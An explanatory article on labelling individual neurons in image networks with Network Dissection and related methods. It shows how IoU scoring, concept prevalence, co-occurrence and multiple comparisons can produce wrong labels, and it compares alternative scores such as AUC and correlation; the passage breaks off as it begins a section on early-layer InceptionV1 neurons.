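# Labelling neurons by their best-matching concept, and why the labels can be wrong

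## How a neuron gets its label from a list of concepts

Neuron labelling means describing in words what a single neuron in a neural network responds to. It is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. A common method uses a fixed list of concepts, such as "car", "grass" or "striped", and a set of images in which the regions showing each concept are already marked. A program records where in each image the neuron is active, compares those regions with the marked ones, and labels the neuron with the concept that fits best.

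Some concept always ranks first, but it can be the wrong one. It may rank first because it tends to appear in the same places as the thing the neuron responds to, or because the list has no word for that thing and every other entry fits even worse. Both errors result from how the comparison works, including which pixels it counts.

### Neurons, activation maps and receptive fields

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "kitchen", through many simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer works on the numbers from the layer before it. A neuron is one of these calculations. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and, in many networks, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. In an example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and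 the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 give an activation of 0.666. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's answers, so nobody decides in advance what a given neuron will respond to.

A convolutional network, the standard design for images when this line of work began, applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image. One neuron therefore produces a grid of numbers, called its activation map. A high value in the upper left of the grid means that something in the upper left of the image activated the neuron. Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers call the whole grid a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in it. Papers on labelling mostly treat the whole channel as one neuron and often call it a unit, hence names like "unit 150".

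Much of the early work used AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers. The first layer has 96 neurons, each with a map of 55 by 55 positions. The fifth has 256 neurons with maps of only 13 by 13 positions, so each position corresponds to a fairly large part of the picture.

A neuron's receptive field is the patch of the input image that can affect its output at one position. It is small in the first layer and grows from layer to layer, because each layer combines neighbouring positions of the one before. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, give its width in AlexNet as 19 pixels after the first layer and 195 pixels after the fifth, in an image a little over 220 pixels wide. The part that matters in practice is smaller. The researchers covered small squares of an image at about 5,000 different places and recorded how much each covering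 changed the neuron's output. In a version of AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, the neurons after the fifth layer depended on a region about 72 pixels wide on average.

### From paid workers to a program

Before the process was automatic, people named neurons by hand. In the same 2014 study, Zhou and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them the 60 image regions that activated a neuron most strongly. The workers wrote down the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and sorted the theme into one of six groups, from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. The researchers added three decoy images to check that the workers were paying attention. In each layer, around 60% of the neurons got a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images. For the rest, the workers found no theme that fitted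 that many, even though they could use any words they liked.

The researchers deliberately gave the workers no dictionary of terms to choose from, because they thought a set list "could bias or limit the identification of interesting properties".

Labelling neurons by hand takes a lot of work. AlexNet's convolutional layers contain nearly 1,400 neurons, so one person labelling all of them looks through more than 80,000 image regions, and later networks are much bigger. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that human evaluation does not scale to networks such as ResNet, a newer design with more than a hundred layers. MIT News reported in *Peering into neural networks* that the old method would have been "cost-prohibitive" for some of the networks they wanted to study.

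So the group, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replaced the workers with a program, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues presented in *Network Dissection* in 2017. The network under study needs no extra training. The researchers run images through it, record the activation maps and compare them with marked concepts. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a later and faster release of the code, takes about 20 minutes on a small ResNet and about two hours on DenseNet161, a much deeper network. The program is faster than the workers, but its labels have to come from the list, whereas the workers could use any words they liked.

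### The list: Broden

The list comes with its own image collection, Broden (short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset). Bau and colleagues assembled it from five existing collections and added colour labels by computer.

| Category | Concepts | Source | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | ADE | 38 |
| Objects | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| Parts of objects | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 |
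| Materials | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Textures | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 |
| Colours | 11 | generated automatically | 59,250 |

In their conference slides, *Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) say the collection has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. The journal version also gives 1,197 concepts. The six counts in the table add up to 1,376, and neither source explains the difference.

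Most annotations of objects, parts and materials are outlines, so every pixel that belongs to a lamp is labelled "lamp". Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image, so every pixel in a picture of a kitchen is labelled "kitchen", including those of a cat on the floor. A program assigns the colour labels by sorting every pixel of every image into one of eleven common colour names.

A pixel can carry several labels at once. In the paper's example, a black pixel that one of the source collections marks as "left front cat leg" counts as "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. The researchers merged synonyms and dropped distinctions of position, such as "left" and "front", so that every concept would correspond to an English word. They also rejected 29 synonyms as too general, such as "machine" for a car, and left out any concept with fewer than ten example images.

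More than nine in ten of the entries in the table are scenes, objects or parts of objects. This suits the original purpose of finding out whether networks develop detectors for meaningful things. The authors acknowledge that a neuron will not score well if the concept it matches is missing from Broden.

### The procedure

To label a neuron in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the program first runs every Broden image through the network and stores the neuron's activation map for each one. Each map has 13 by 13 positions, so the 63,305 images produce about 10.7 million numbers.

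Next it sets a threshold that the neuron's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. Around 53,500 positions are above the threshold, or less than one per image on average. Each neuron gets its own threshold, so a neuron with generally large outputs does not have a larger active region than one with small outputs. The label depends only on the positions above the threshold.

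The map is much coarser than the outlines in Broden, so the program enlarges it to the size of the annotation. It places each value at the centre of the matching receptive field and fills in the pixels between by blending the nearest values (bilinear interpolation). Then it makes the enlarged map binary by turning on each pixel whose value reaches the threshold and turning off the rest. This gives the neuron an outline in each image, in the same format as the outlines for "lamp" or "car". The outline can be a few pixels off because the neuron may not respond to the exact centre of its receptive field.

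The program then compares the neuron's outline with the outline of every concept. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU: the area that two regions share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. For neuron *k* and concept *c*,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here *x* runs over the images, *M* is the set of pixels where the neuron is on, *L* is the set of pixels marked with the concept, and the vertical bars count pixels. A score of 1 means that the two sets are identical in every image, and 0 means that they share no pixels in any image. The score for "lamp" falls when the neuron is off on lamp pixels and also when it is on elsewhere.

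In the six-by-six-pixel example image below, L marks pixels of a lamp where the neuron is off, N marks pixels outside the lamp where the neuron is on, B marks lamp pixels where the neuron is on, and a dot marks all other pixels.

```
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  L  L  .  .  .
.  L  B  B  .  .
.  L  B  B  N  .
.  .  .  .  N  .
.  .  .  .  .  .
```

The lamp covers 8 pixels and the neuron 6. They share 4 and together cover 10, so the IoU on this image alone is 4/10, or 0.4. Suppose a table fills the bottom two rows. It covers 12 pixels and shares one with the neuron, so its IoU is 1/17, or about 0.06.

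The formula adds up pixels over all images before it divides, so images with no overlap still count. Say a second image contains a lamp of 5 pixels to which the neuron does not respond, and in a third image the neuron is on at 3 pixels that show neither a lamp nor a table. The score for "lamp" falls to 4/(10 + 5 + 3), or 0.22, and the score for "table" to 1/(17 + 3), or 0.05. The neuron gets the label "lamp". (In this toy case it is on at about 8% of all pixels, far more than the real procedure allows.)

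The source collections do not all label the same things. For example, a close-up from the texture collection may show an object that nobody has outlined. If such images counted towards an object concept's score, a neuron would lose points for responding to a real object that has no label. The program therefore scores an object concept only on images with at least one object label, a texture concept only on images with at least one texture label, and so on. As a result, the scores compared to choose a neuron's label can come from different sets of images.

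For the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the comparison produces around 306,000 scores. The program keeps the highest of each neuron's 1,197 scores. If that score exceeds 0.04, Bau and colleagues call the neuron a detector for that concept. A neuron can pass this threshold for several concepts, as the toy neuron does for "lamp" and "table", but the program records only the highest-scoring one as its label, even when the next scores almost as high.

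### How much the numbers mean

The cutoff of 0.04 is low. If the neuron's active region and the concept's region are equal in size, they reach it by sharing about 8% of their area. Typical labels score higher, but not by much. In an AlexNet trained to classify 365 kinds of places, Zhou and colleagues list unit 79 as "car" with an IoU of 0.13, which for regions of equal size means a shared area of 23%, and unit 107 as "road" with 0.15. A "train" neuron in ResNet-152, one of the better matches in the original paper, scores 0.293. Scores are low partly because the maps are coarse and the activation threshold leaves the neuron only a small active region, so a modest score does not by itself mean that the label is wrong.

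In that same AlexNet layer, 81 of the 256 neurons passed the 0.04 mark with an object as their label, covering 40 different objects. Other neurons passed it with a texture, a scene, a part or a material. Neurons that score below the mark also have a best match, but Bau and colleagues do not count it. They defend 0.04 by noting that a different mark changes the number of detectors in every network but not the ranking of the networks. That is a good reason to use it for comparing networks, which is their main purpose, but it does not show that any particular neuron's label is correct.

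The authors tested whether neurons match concepts simply because there are 1,197 concepts to choose from. They replaced the 256 neurons with 256 random mixtures of them, built so that the layer lost no information, and applied the same procedure. The number of distinct concepts above the mark fell by 80%, so the length of the list doesn't explain most of the matches. Individual neurons do line up with regions that people have words for. But this control only compares neurons with random mixtures, so it can't show whether "car" is a better name for unit 79 than "wheel" or "shiny metal".

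The label also depends on the activation threshold. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues varied the share of positions counted as active from 0.25% to 4%. At looser thresholds, the labels shifted towards colours, textures and large regions. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to paintings and another to horses, but at a loose threshold both match the colour brown better than any other concept. At tighter thresholds, they found fewer objects. They chose 0.5% to bring out specific concepts, but the same neuron can be labelled "horse" or "brown" depending on the threshold the researcher picks.

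Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) revised the method in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, changing several of these settings. They used the top 1% of activity and extended the list to 1,825 concepts. Most of the added concepts are parts, because the researchers split each object into top, bottom, left and right halves. They removed scenes and textures. They also replaced the annotations in Broden with a segmentation model, a second network that outlines concepts in any image. The method therefore no longer needs a fixed set of annotated pictures, but its reference is less reliable. The segmentation model's average IoU with human outlines of objects is only 23.4%. The label is still the concept with the highest IoU.

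### Overlap, detection and use

Someone who writes "unit 79 is a car neuron" may mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that, in this collection of images, the places where the neuron is most active overlap more with the places marked "car" than with those marked as any other concept on the list. The IoU measures this overlap. On the project page for the method, Bau, Zhou and colleagues describe it as measuring "the alignment between unit response and a set of concepts".

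Saying that a neuron detects cars makes the stronger claim that it responds to cars because they are cars. It would then also respond to a car in an unfamiliar setting and stay inactive when everything but the car is there. Overlap cannot establish this, since a neuron that responds to dark tyres or wet asphalt will also be active on and around cars. In the 2017 paper, however, overlap counts as detection by definition, because the IoU is called a neuron's accuracy "in detecting concept c" and any neuron above 0.04 is called a detector. Human raters also judged whether the labels fitted, with results that varied from layer to layer, but they too were looking at the images that activate the neuron most.

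The 2020 paper offers a better test for one neuron, unit 150 in the scene-recognition network VGG-16, which is labelled "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%. Bau and colleagues tried it on ImageNet, a different collection in which each picture has one main object. Using only the neuron's peak activation, they could tell airliners and warplanes from everything else with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. So a neuron with a low IoU can be a fairly good detector. But the neuron may be responding to the sky and runways that tend to appear in photographs of aircraft in any collection.

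The final claim is that the network uses the neuron as a sign of cars when it computes its answer. The 2017 version of Network Dissection cannot test this, because it only observes the neuron and never interferes with it. Bau and colleagues raised the issue themselves in 2020, asking whether a neuron that is active on trees reflects "a spurious correlation" or has a causal role. They tested this by switching neurons off, a technique called ablation. When they switched off the four of the layer's 512 neurons that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts, accuracy on ski resorts fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. These four were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree.

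From this and similar results for other scenes, the paper concludes that the object detection in that layer "is not spurious". The experiment shows that the network depends on these neurons to recognize ski resorts. It is less clear whether the network depends on the "snow" neuron as a detector of snow, because silencing a neuron that responded to any large white surface could impair recognition just as much.

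## How a wrong concept can get the highest score

A neuron that responds to any large white surface can be labelled "snow" if no other concept on the list overlaps more with its activity. The overlap a concept needs to become the label depends partly on the neuron and partly on how much of the image collection the concept covers.

### The score in three quantities

Let *a* be the share of all pixels at which the neuron is on. Let *p* be the concept's prevalence, the share of all pixels that carry its label. Let *r* be the share of the neuron's active area that lies on the concept. The neuron and the concept then share an area of *ar*. Adding *a* and *p* counts this shared area twice, so the area that at least one of them covers is *a* + *p* − *ar*, and

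$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{ar}{a + p - ar}$$

Only *r* measures how much the neuron's activity favours the concept. The researcher sets *a* by choosing the activation threshold, and *p* depends on which images are in the collection.

Network Dissection sets its threshold so that *a* is about 0.005. For a concept that also covers 0.5% of the pixels, the formula simplifies to *r*/(2 − *r*), which exceeds the 0.04 cutoff when *r* is above 7.7%. A neuron can therefore count as a detector of the concept even if 92% of its active area lies outside it. The cutoff is still far above chance, because if the neuron's activity were unrelated to the concept, *r* would equal *p*, here 0.5%, and the IoU would be 0.0025.

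Common concepts have the opposite problem. If the neuron's whole active area lies on the concept, *r* is 1 and the IoU is *a*/*p*. When *a* is 0.005, the value used in the table, the IoU falls below 0.04 once *p* exceeds 0.125, so even a neuron that responds only to that concept fails the threshold.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of active area needed to reach 0.04 |
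|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 4.6% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 7.7% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 11.5% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19.2% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42.3% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 80.8% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |

This puts colours at a disadvantage. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of the pixels. A neuron must have 74% of its active area on such a colour to reach the mark, and it can't score above 0.055. For an object that covers 1% of the pixels, about 12% of the active area is enough.

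These figures are approximate because *a* varies between concepts. The 0.5% refers to all positions in all images, but the program scores each concept only on images that have a label of the same category, so *a* and the prevalence both have to be measured on those images alone. Suppose a neuron responds to stripes and is on at 3% of the pixels in the texture images. For texture concepts, *a* is then 0.03, and a perfect match passes at any prevalence up to 75%.

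### A blue detector labelled "sky"

In this invented example, a neuron is on only at blue pixels, and its active area is 0.5% of all pixels. Blue covers 8% of the collection and sky covers 4%. Sky makes up 60% of the neuron's active area, and the rest is blue cars, swimming pools and shirts.

| Concept | *p* | *r* | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.08 | 1.0 | 0.005/0.080 = 0.0625 |
| Sky | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.003/0.042 = 0.0714 |

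The program labels the neuron "sky". Two fifths of the neuron's active area is not sky, and it never responds to a grey sky, but "sky" still scores higher than "blue", which fits the whole active area. Both concepts pass the 0.04 threshold, but the program records only the one with the highest score, so the result doesn't include "blue".

"Blue" loses because it is common. The neuron's active area is small compared with either concept, so most blue pixels and most sky pixels are off, and every one of them lowers the score. There are twice as many blue pixels to miss. In general, a concept with prevalence *p* beats a perfect match with the higher prevalence *P* when

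$$r > \frac{a + p}{a + P}$$

Here the right-hand side is 0.045/0.085, so "sky" scores higher than the correct concept once 53% of the active area lies on sky. When *a* is very small, the condition is roughly *r* > *p*/*P*, so a concept half as common as the correct one scores higher if it covers more than about half of the active area.

A looser activation threshold would change the label. If 60% of the active area stayed on sky, "sky" and "blue" would tie at an IoU of 0.25 when the neuron was active on 2% of the pixels, and "blue" would win when it was active on more. Loosening the threshold favours common concepts, which fits the finding that one neuron matched "horse" at the standard threshold and "brown" at a loose one. This helps label the blue neuron correctly, but it may well spoil the label of a neuron that really does respond to horses.

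Scoring by category can make a wrong label slightly more likely. "Blue" is scored on every image, but "sky" is an object, so it is scored only on images with object labels. If the neuron turns on at blue cloth in a texture close-up with no object labels, the program leaves out that image when it scores "sky", and the mistake doesn't lower the score.

Human raters might not notice the error either. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. If about 60% of the regions showed sky, raters would accept "sky". In a similar case with a real neuron, in the first layer of AlexNet, the program chose the label "sky" and people described the neuron as "blue".

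### Neighbours, parts and shared appearance

The formula doesn't account for why the active area lies on the concept, so anything that reliably appears in the same place as the concept can raise *r*. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a neuron in a chest X-ray network that appears to detect lung opacity but actually responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images.

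Outlines give some protection against this. A neuron that responds to the road in front of cars is active mostly outside the car outlines, so the score for "car" gains little. The protection is weaker where the activation map is coarse, because the enlarged active region extends beyond what the neuron responds to. Outlines give no protection for scenes, since every pixel of a kitchen photograph is labelled "kitchen". If nearly all the cookers in the scene images are in kitchens, then nearly all the active area of a neuron that responds to cookers is labelled "kitchen".

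A whole object can also score higher than the part a neuron detects. In another invented case, wheels cover 0.1% of the pixels and cars cover 2%. A neuron is on at every wheel pixel, but the threshold fixes its active area at 0.5% of the pixels, so four fifths of that area must lie on something other than wheels. The IoU for "wheel" is 0.001/0.005, or 0.20. If the extra area falls mostly on the bodywork around the wheels, so that 90% of the active area is on cars, "car" scores 0.0045/0.0205, or 0.22, and the neuron is labelled "car". The reverse can happen too. If a neuron responds to entire animals but most strongly to their heads, the top 0.5% of its activity may lie almost entirely on heads, and "head" can then score higher than "animal".

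Labels can also be wrong because different things look alike. Bau and colleagues present two neurons from GoogLeNet, another image network, as among its best detectors of dogs and airplanes. The "dog" neuron, with an IoU of 0.152, also responds to horses. The "airplane" neuron, with an IoU of 0.144, responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets. Bau and colleagues call these generalizations of the concepts, but "white ellipsoid" may be a better description of the second neuron, since a jet's fuselage is also a white ellipsoid. In AlexNet's fourth layer, the program labelled a neuron "crosswalk" that people described as "horizontal lines".

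Zhou and colleagues found a further hint when they took an AlexNet trained to recognize objects and trained it further to recognize places. Of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer, 117 changed their label. The researchers compared the old and new concepts of these neurons and sorted them by what the two had in common:

| What the old and new concepts shared | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Similar shape | 47 |
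| Similar texture | 31 |
| Similar colours | 18 |
| Similar type of object | 13 |
| No clear similarity | 8 |

One neuron's label changed from white dogs to waterfalls. The additional training changed the network's weights, so many of these neurons may have started responding to something new. But we would also expect this pattern if some of them had detected a shape, texture or colour all along, and their labels had moved to whichever object best displayed it.

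### Picking the best of 1,197

A wrong concept can also get the highest score by chance. Each of a neuron's 1,197 scores is an estimate from a limited set of images, so some come out too high. The highest score is more likely than the others to be one of these overestimates, and the risk grows with the number of candidate concepts. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, takes its title from a well-known demonstration of the problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many regions of the fish's brain without correcting for their number, so some regions seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper describes a similar test on the language model BERT with its weights set at random. It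 runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and looks for correlations between the model's activity and whether a sentence is positive or negative. Some correlations pass the usual 5% significance level, although the model has learned nothing. The paper notes that these correlations are weak and that a standard correction would remove them.

In Network Dissection, this matters most for rare concepts. With *a* at 0.005, an unrelated neuron has an expected IoU below 0.005 for any concept, so its IoU would have to be at least eight times the expected value by chance to reach the threshold. That is unlikely when the score is based on thousands of images. But the average scene in Broden has only 38 images, and some concepts have as few as ten, so a handful of images can decide the score.

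Yan and colleagues work out how far the winner can fall short. They treat labelling as machine learning in reverse: training searches for a network that matches a human concept, and labelling searches for a concept that matches a neuron. This allows them to adapt a standard result from learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true score of the winning concept is no more than 2ε below that of the best concept on the list. For the IoU,

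$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where |*C*| is the number of concepts and *n* is the number of examples on which the neuron or the concept is on. To get this, they divide the permitted chance of error, δ, equally among all the concepts, so that the estimates hold for the whole list at once. The length of the list enters only through a logarithm. At δ = 5%, going from one concept to 1,197 makes ε about 1.7 times larger, which four times as many examples would more than offset.

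Confirming a small difference still takes a lot of data. In the invented example, "sky" beats "blue" by 0.009. The formula guarantees this order only if ε is below half that difference, which requires about 270,000 independent examples. Pixels from the same image do not count as independent. The bound is a worst case, so fewer examples may be enough in practice. But no amount of data would correct the label, because "sky" does have the higher IoU and a larger sample would only confirm this with more certainty.

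The paper's second proposal has the same limit. Yan and colleagues resample the image collection 100 times, with repeats allowed, and run the labelling method on each sample. They then add labels to a set, most frequent first, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 results. For neurons in ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, a method that uses a model trained on images and text. Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept. The proof assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true score is higher than every other concept's by a fixed margin. The bound therefore doesn't cover features with no name on the list, or "blue", whose true score doesn't exceed every other concept's by that margin.

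*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) applies significance tests directly to neuron labels, in networks that process tables of data. It measures the mutual information between a neuron and each concept, which is how much the neuron's activity reveals about whether the concept is present. A concept's selectivity, *s*, is its share of the neuron's total mutual information over all *C* concepts. If no neuron favoured any concept, a selectivity of *s* or more would occur with probability (1 − *s*)^(*C*−1). To correct for the number of comparisons, the method multiplies the smaller of two such probabilities by twice the number of neuron–concept pairs.

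For a layer and a list of Network Dissection's size, 256 neurons and 1,197 concepts, a concept would need only about 1.4% of the neuron's total to be significant at the 5% level. Dozens of concepts could pass this test for the same neuron. The test helps rule out luck, but it doesn't show which of them is the right name. *ConceptTracer* (2026), which builds an interactive tool on the same kind of measure, notes that selectivity considers only the listed concepts and tends to be higher when the list is shorter. Deleting the correct concept from the list would therefore make the wrong ones look more selective.

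### Rotated and untrained networks

The best evidence that Network Dissection's matches are more than chance comes from a test on AlexNet. Random mixtures of the network's neurons matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the neurons themselves. Earlier research had found that single neurons were no easier to interpret than random combinations of them. If that were right, the mixtures should have matched about as many concepts as the neurons did.

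Bau and colleagues made the mixtures by applying a random rotation, which turns each neuron into a weighted sum of all 256 and can be reversed exactly. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, and the drop grew with the degree of rotation. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects, and the number of matched concepts fell in both.

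They also checked whether the network could still use the rotated layer by retraining the layers above it, once with the rotation and once without. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it. The rotated layer was nearly as useful to the network, but far fewer of its neurons matched any concept on the list.

Still, about a fifth of the distinct concepts remained after the rotation, so some random mixtures also get labels. A few looked convincing. For example, the images that most activated one mixture labelled "head" appeared highly consistent, and the poorer match was visible only in the IoU over the whole collection.

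An untrained network provides another control. Bau and colleagues ran the method on an AlexNet with random weights, which ranks below all the trained networks in their charts. The paper shows the result only as a bar and doesn't discuss it. A number would be useful, because an untrained network might not score zero. Even with random weights, the first layer gives larger outputs for some colours and edges than for others, and a colour or texture concept might match those outputs.

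*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should use such controls routinely and that different controls test different things. An untrained network shows how many matches come from the architecture and the images alone. A rotation shows whether the matches belong to individual neurons or to the layer. The paper warns in particular about effects that are large compared with chance but not with a randomized network, because correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't remove them.

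Neither control can identify a wrong label, because both count labels over a whole layer, and a label chosen through correlation adds to the count just as a correct one does. The invented blue neuron would probably pass both. Mixing it with 255 other neurons would dilute its response to blue, so its overlap with sky would shrink and the label "sky" would disappear. An untrained network would be unlikely to have such a clean blue detector in a late layer. The label "sky" would therefore look like something the network had learned, which is partly true, since the network did learn to respond to blue, and blue areas are often sky.

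### Would another score choose better?

The IoU combines two simpler measures. One is *r*, the share of the active area that lies on the concept. The other is coverage, the share of the concept's area where the neuron is on, which equals *ar*/*p*. These measures are called precision and recall, but which is which varies between papers. If we treat the neuron as a detector for the concept, *r* is precision and coverage is recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the concept to predict the neuron's activity, which swaps the two names.

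The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is the same under either convention. It equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU) and always ranks concepts in the same order as the IoU. Correlation measures how far the neuron and the concept rise and fall together, relative to how much each varies. Applied to the invented example, with the neuron simply on or off at each pixel, the scores are:

| Score | Blue | Sky | Label |
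|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active area on the concept (*r*) | 1.00 | 0.60 | blue |
| Coverage (*ar*/*p*) | 0.063 | 0.075 | sky |
| IoU | 0.063 | 0.071 | sky |
| F1 | 0.118 | 0.133 | sky |
| Correlation | 0.24 | 0.20 | blue |

The first measure scores this case correctly, but it would also give a perfect score to "blue or green" or any other concept broad enough to include everything the neuron responds to. Coverage tends to favor concepts that are too narrow, because a very narrow concept can lie entirely inside the active area.

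Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) replaced IoU in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* because they were concerned that scores as small as Network Dissection's might be random. Their method, INVERT, needs only labels for whole images and scores each concept by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the neuron is more active on a random image with the concept than on a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the neuron is more active on every image with the concept than on any image without it. AUC uses the full range of activations, so it needs no activation threshold.

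The AUC also has a standard significance test, the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether the neuron's activations differ between images with and without the concept. In one of the paper's examples, a deliberately poor label fails with a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels have p-values below 0.005. But the test is for one neuron and one concept, and INVERT's list for ImageNet has 1,473 concepts. If none of them were related to the neuron, about 74 would still pass at the 5% level by chance, so the best match from the whole list has to meet a stricter standard.

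Bykov and colleagues tested both methods on output neurons, whose correct labels are known because each neuron stands for one class. In a ResNet18 with 1,000 classes, INVERT named the right class for 73.2% of the neurons and Network Dissection for 19.2%. The comparison isn't quite fair to Network Dissection, because these neurons produce one number per image rather than a map, and the outlines it needed came from rectangles drawn around objects. The methods were much closer on two networks that do produce maps. INVERT scored 98.8% and Network Dissection 95.1% on one, and both scored 95.2% on the other.

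The choice of score greatly affects the result for neurons inside a network. The researchers labelled the neurons in two layers of a ResNet18 trained on places and calculated both scores for each method's labels. The table gives the averages.

| Layer and method | IoU | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, INVERT's labels | 0.006 | 0.90 |
| Layer 4, Network Dissection's labels | 0.058 | 0.84 |
| Layer 3, INVERT's labels | 0.001 | 0.88 |
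| Layer 3, Network Dissection's labels | 0.012 | 0.55 |

In both layers, INVERT's labels have less than a seventh of the IoU of Network Dissection's labels, so the two methods must often choose different concepts. In layer 3, Network Dissection's labels have an AUC barely above chance, though most of them would also fall below the method's own IoU threshold of 0.04.

A better scoring method can't find the right label if that label isn't in the list of concepts. INVERT labelled one neuron in a ResNet18 "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues then added 100 images with text watermarks, half in Chinese and half in Latin script, along with a concept for each script. INVERT now labelled the same, unchanged neuron "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

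### Two checks on the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 scores from earlier studies and standard statistics by testing whether each was higher for a correct concept than for a damaged copy of it. They start with the concept that best fits a neuron. The Missing Labels Test removes a random half of its labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds labels at random until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

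The paper illustrates this with a neuron that is on for pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both score 1 on *r*. "Dog", "cat" and "pet" all score 1 on coverage. Only "pet" scores 1 on IoU, where "dog" scores 0.67 and "animal" scores 0.5.

The researchers ran both tests on vision and language networks, and also on simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly. They counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001, after rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of the neurons in every version. These are some of the averages for real neurons:

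| Score | Missing Labels Test | Extra Labels Test | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active inputs with the concept (*r*) | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Coverage | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| AUC as INVERT uses it | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |

Two other scores passed: cosine similarity and AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve.

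Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which neuron and concept agree. If the neuron is off and the concept is absent in 99.9% of the images, they already agree on nearly all of them, and removing half the concept's labels barely changes the accuracy. The AUC has a similar weakness. Suppose a neuron is on for all pets and nothing else, pets appear in 0.1% of the images, and half of them are dogs. The AUC for "pet" is 1. The AUC for "dog" is still 0.99975, because there are so few cat pictures compared with images without any pet. The IoU for "dog" is 0.5. Bykov and colleagues knew about this tendency towards narrow labels and let the user set a minimum share of images that a concept must cover, which gives broader labels with a lower AUC.

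The IoU passes both tests even on the blue neuron, which it labels "sky". Removing half the blue labels at random lowers the neuron's score for "blue" from 0.0625 to 0.059, and doubling the number of blue labels lowers it to 0.031. The tests miss the wrong label because they only compare a concept with damaged copies of itself, and "sky" is a different concept that covers fewer pixels than "blue" but still contains most of the active area. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a score to be reliable.

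They also tested the scores on neurons whose concept is known, measuring how consistently each score ranked correct neuron-concept pairs above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is near 0, correlation reached 0.88, the IoU and F1 both reached 0.81, and the AUC as INVERT uses it reached 0.76. The researchers think correlation does better partly because it uses the actual activations, whereas the IoU uses a threshold to reduce them to on or off, and no single threshold suits every neuron. Most of these neurons were in output layers, and the researchers caution that neurons deeper inside a network may behave differently.

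Correlation is less sensitive to prevalence than the IoU, but it does not remove the problem. In the invented example, "sky" overtakes "blue" on the IoU when sky covers 53% of the active area. On correlation, sky has to cover a little over 70%, which could easily happen for a blue detector in a collection with many outdoor photographs.

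## Early-layer neurons labelled as objects

Real neurons with labels like the invented "sky" are easiest to spot in the first few layers of a network. A neuron there computes its output from a small patch of the image in only a few steps. If its best match is "cat", either the network recognizes cats surprisingly early or the label is wrong.

### Whiskers labelled "cat"

One example comes from InceptionV1, an image network also known as GoogLeNet. In 2020, interpretability researchers published a guide to its first five layers, which contain 1,056 neurons. They sorted the neurons into families by what each one seemed to detect. For each neuron, they examined photographs that activated it, its feature visualization (an image optimized to activate the neuron strongly), and the weights connecting it to the layers before and after it.

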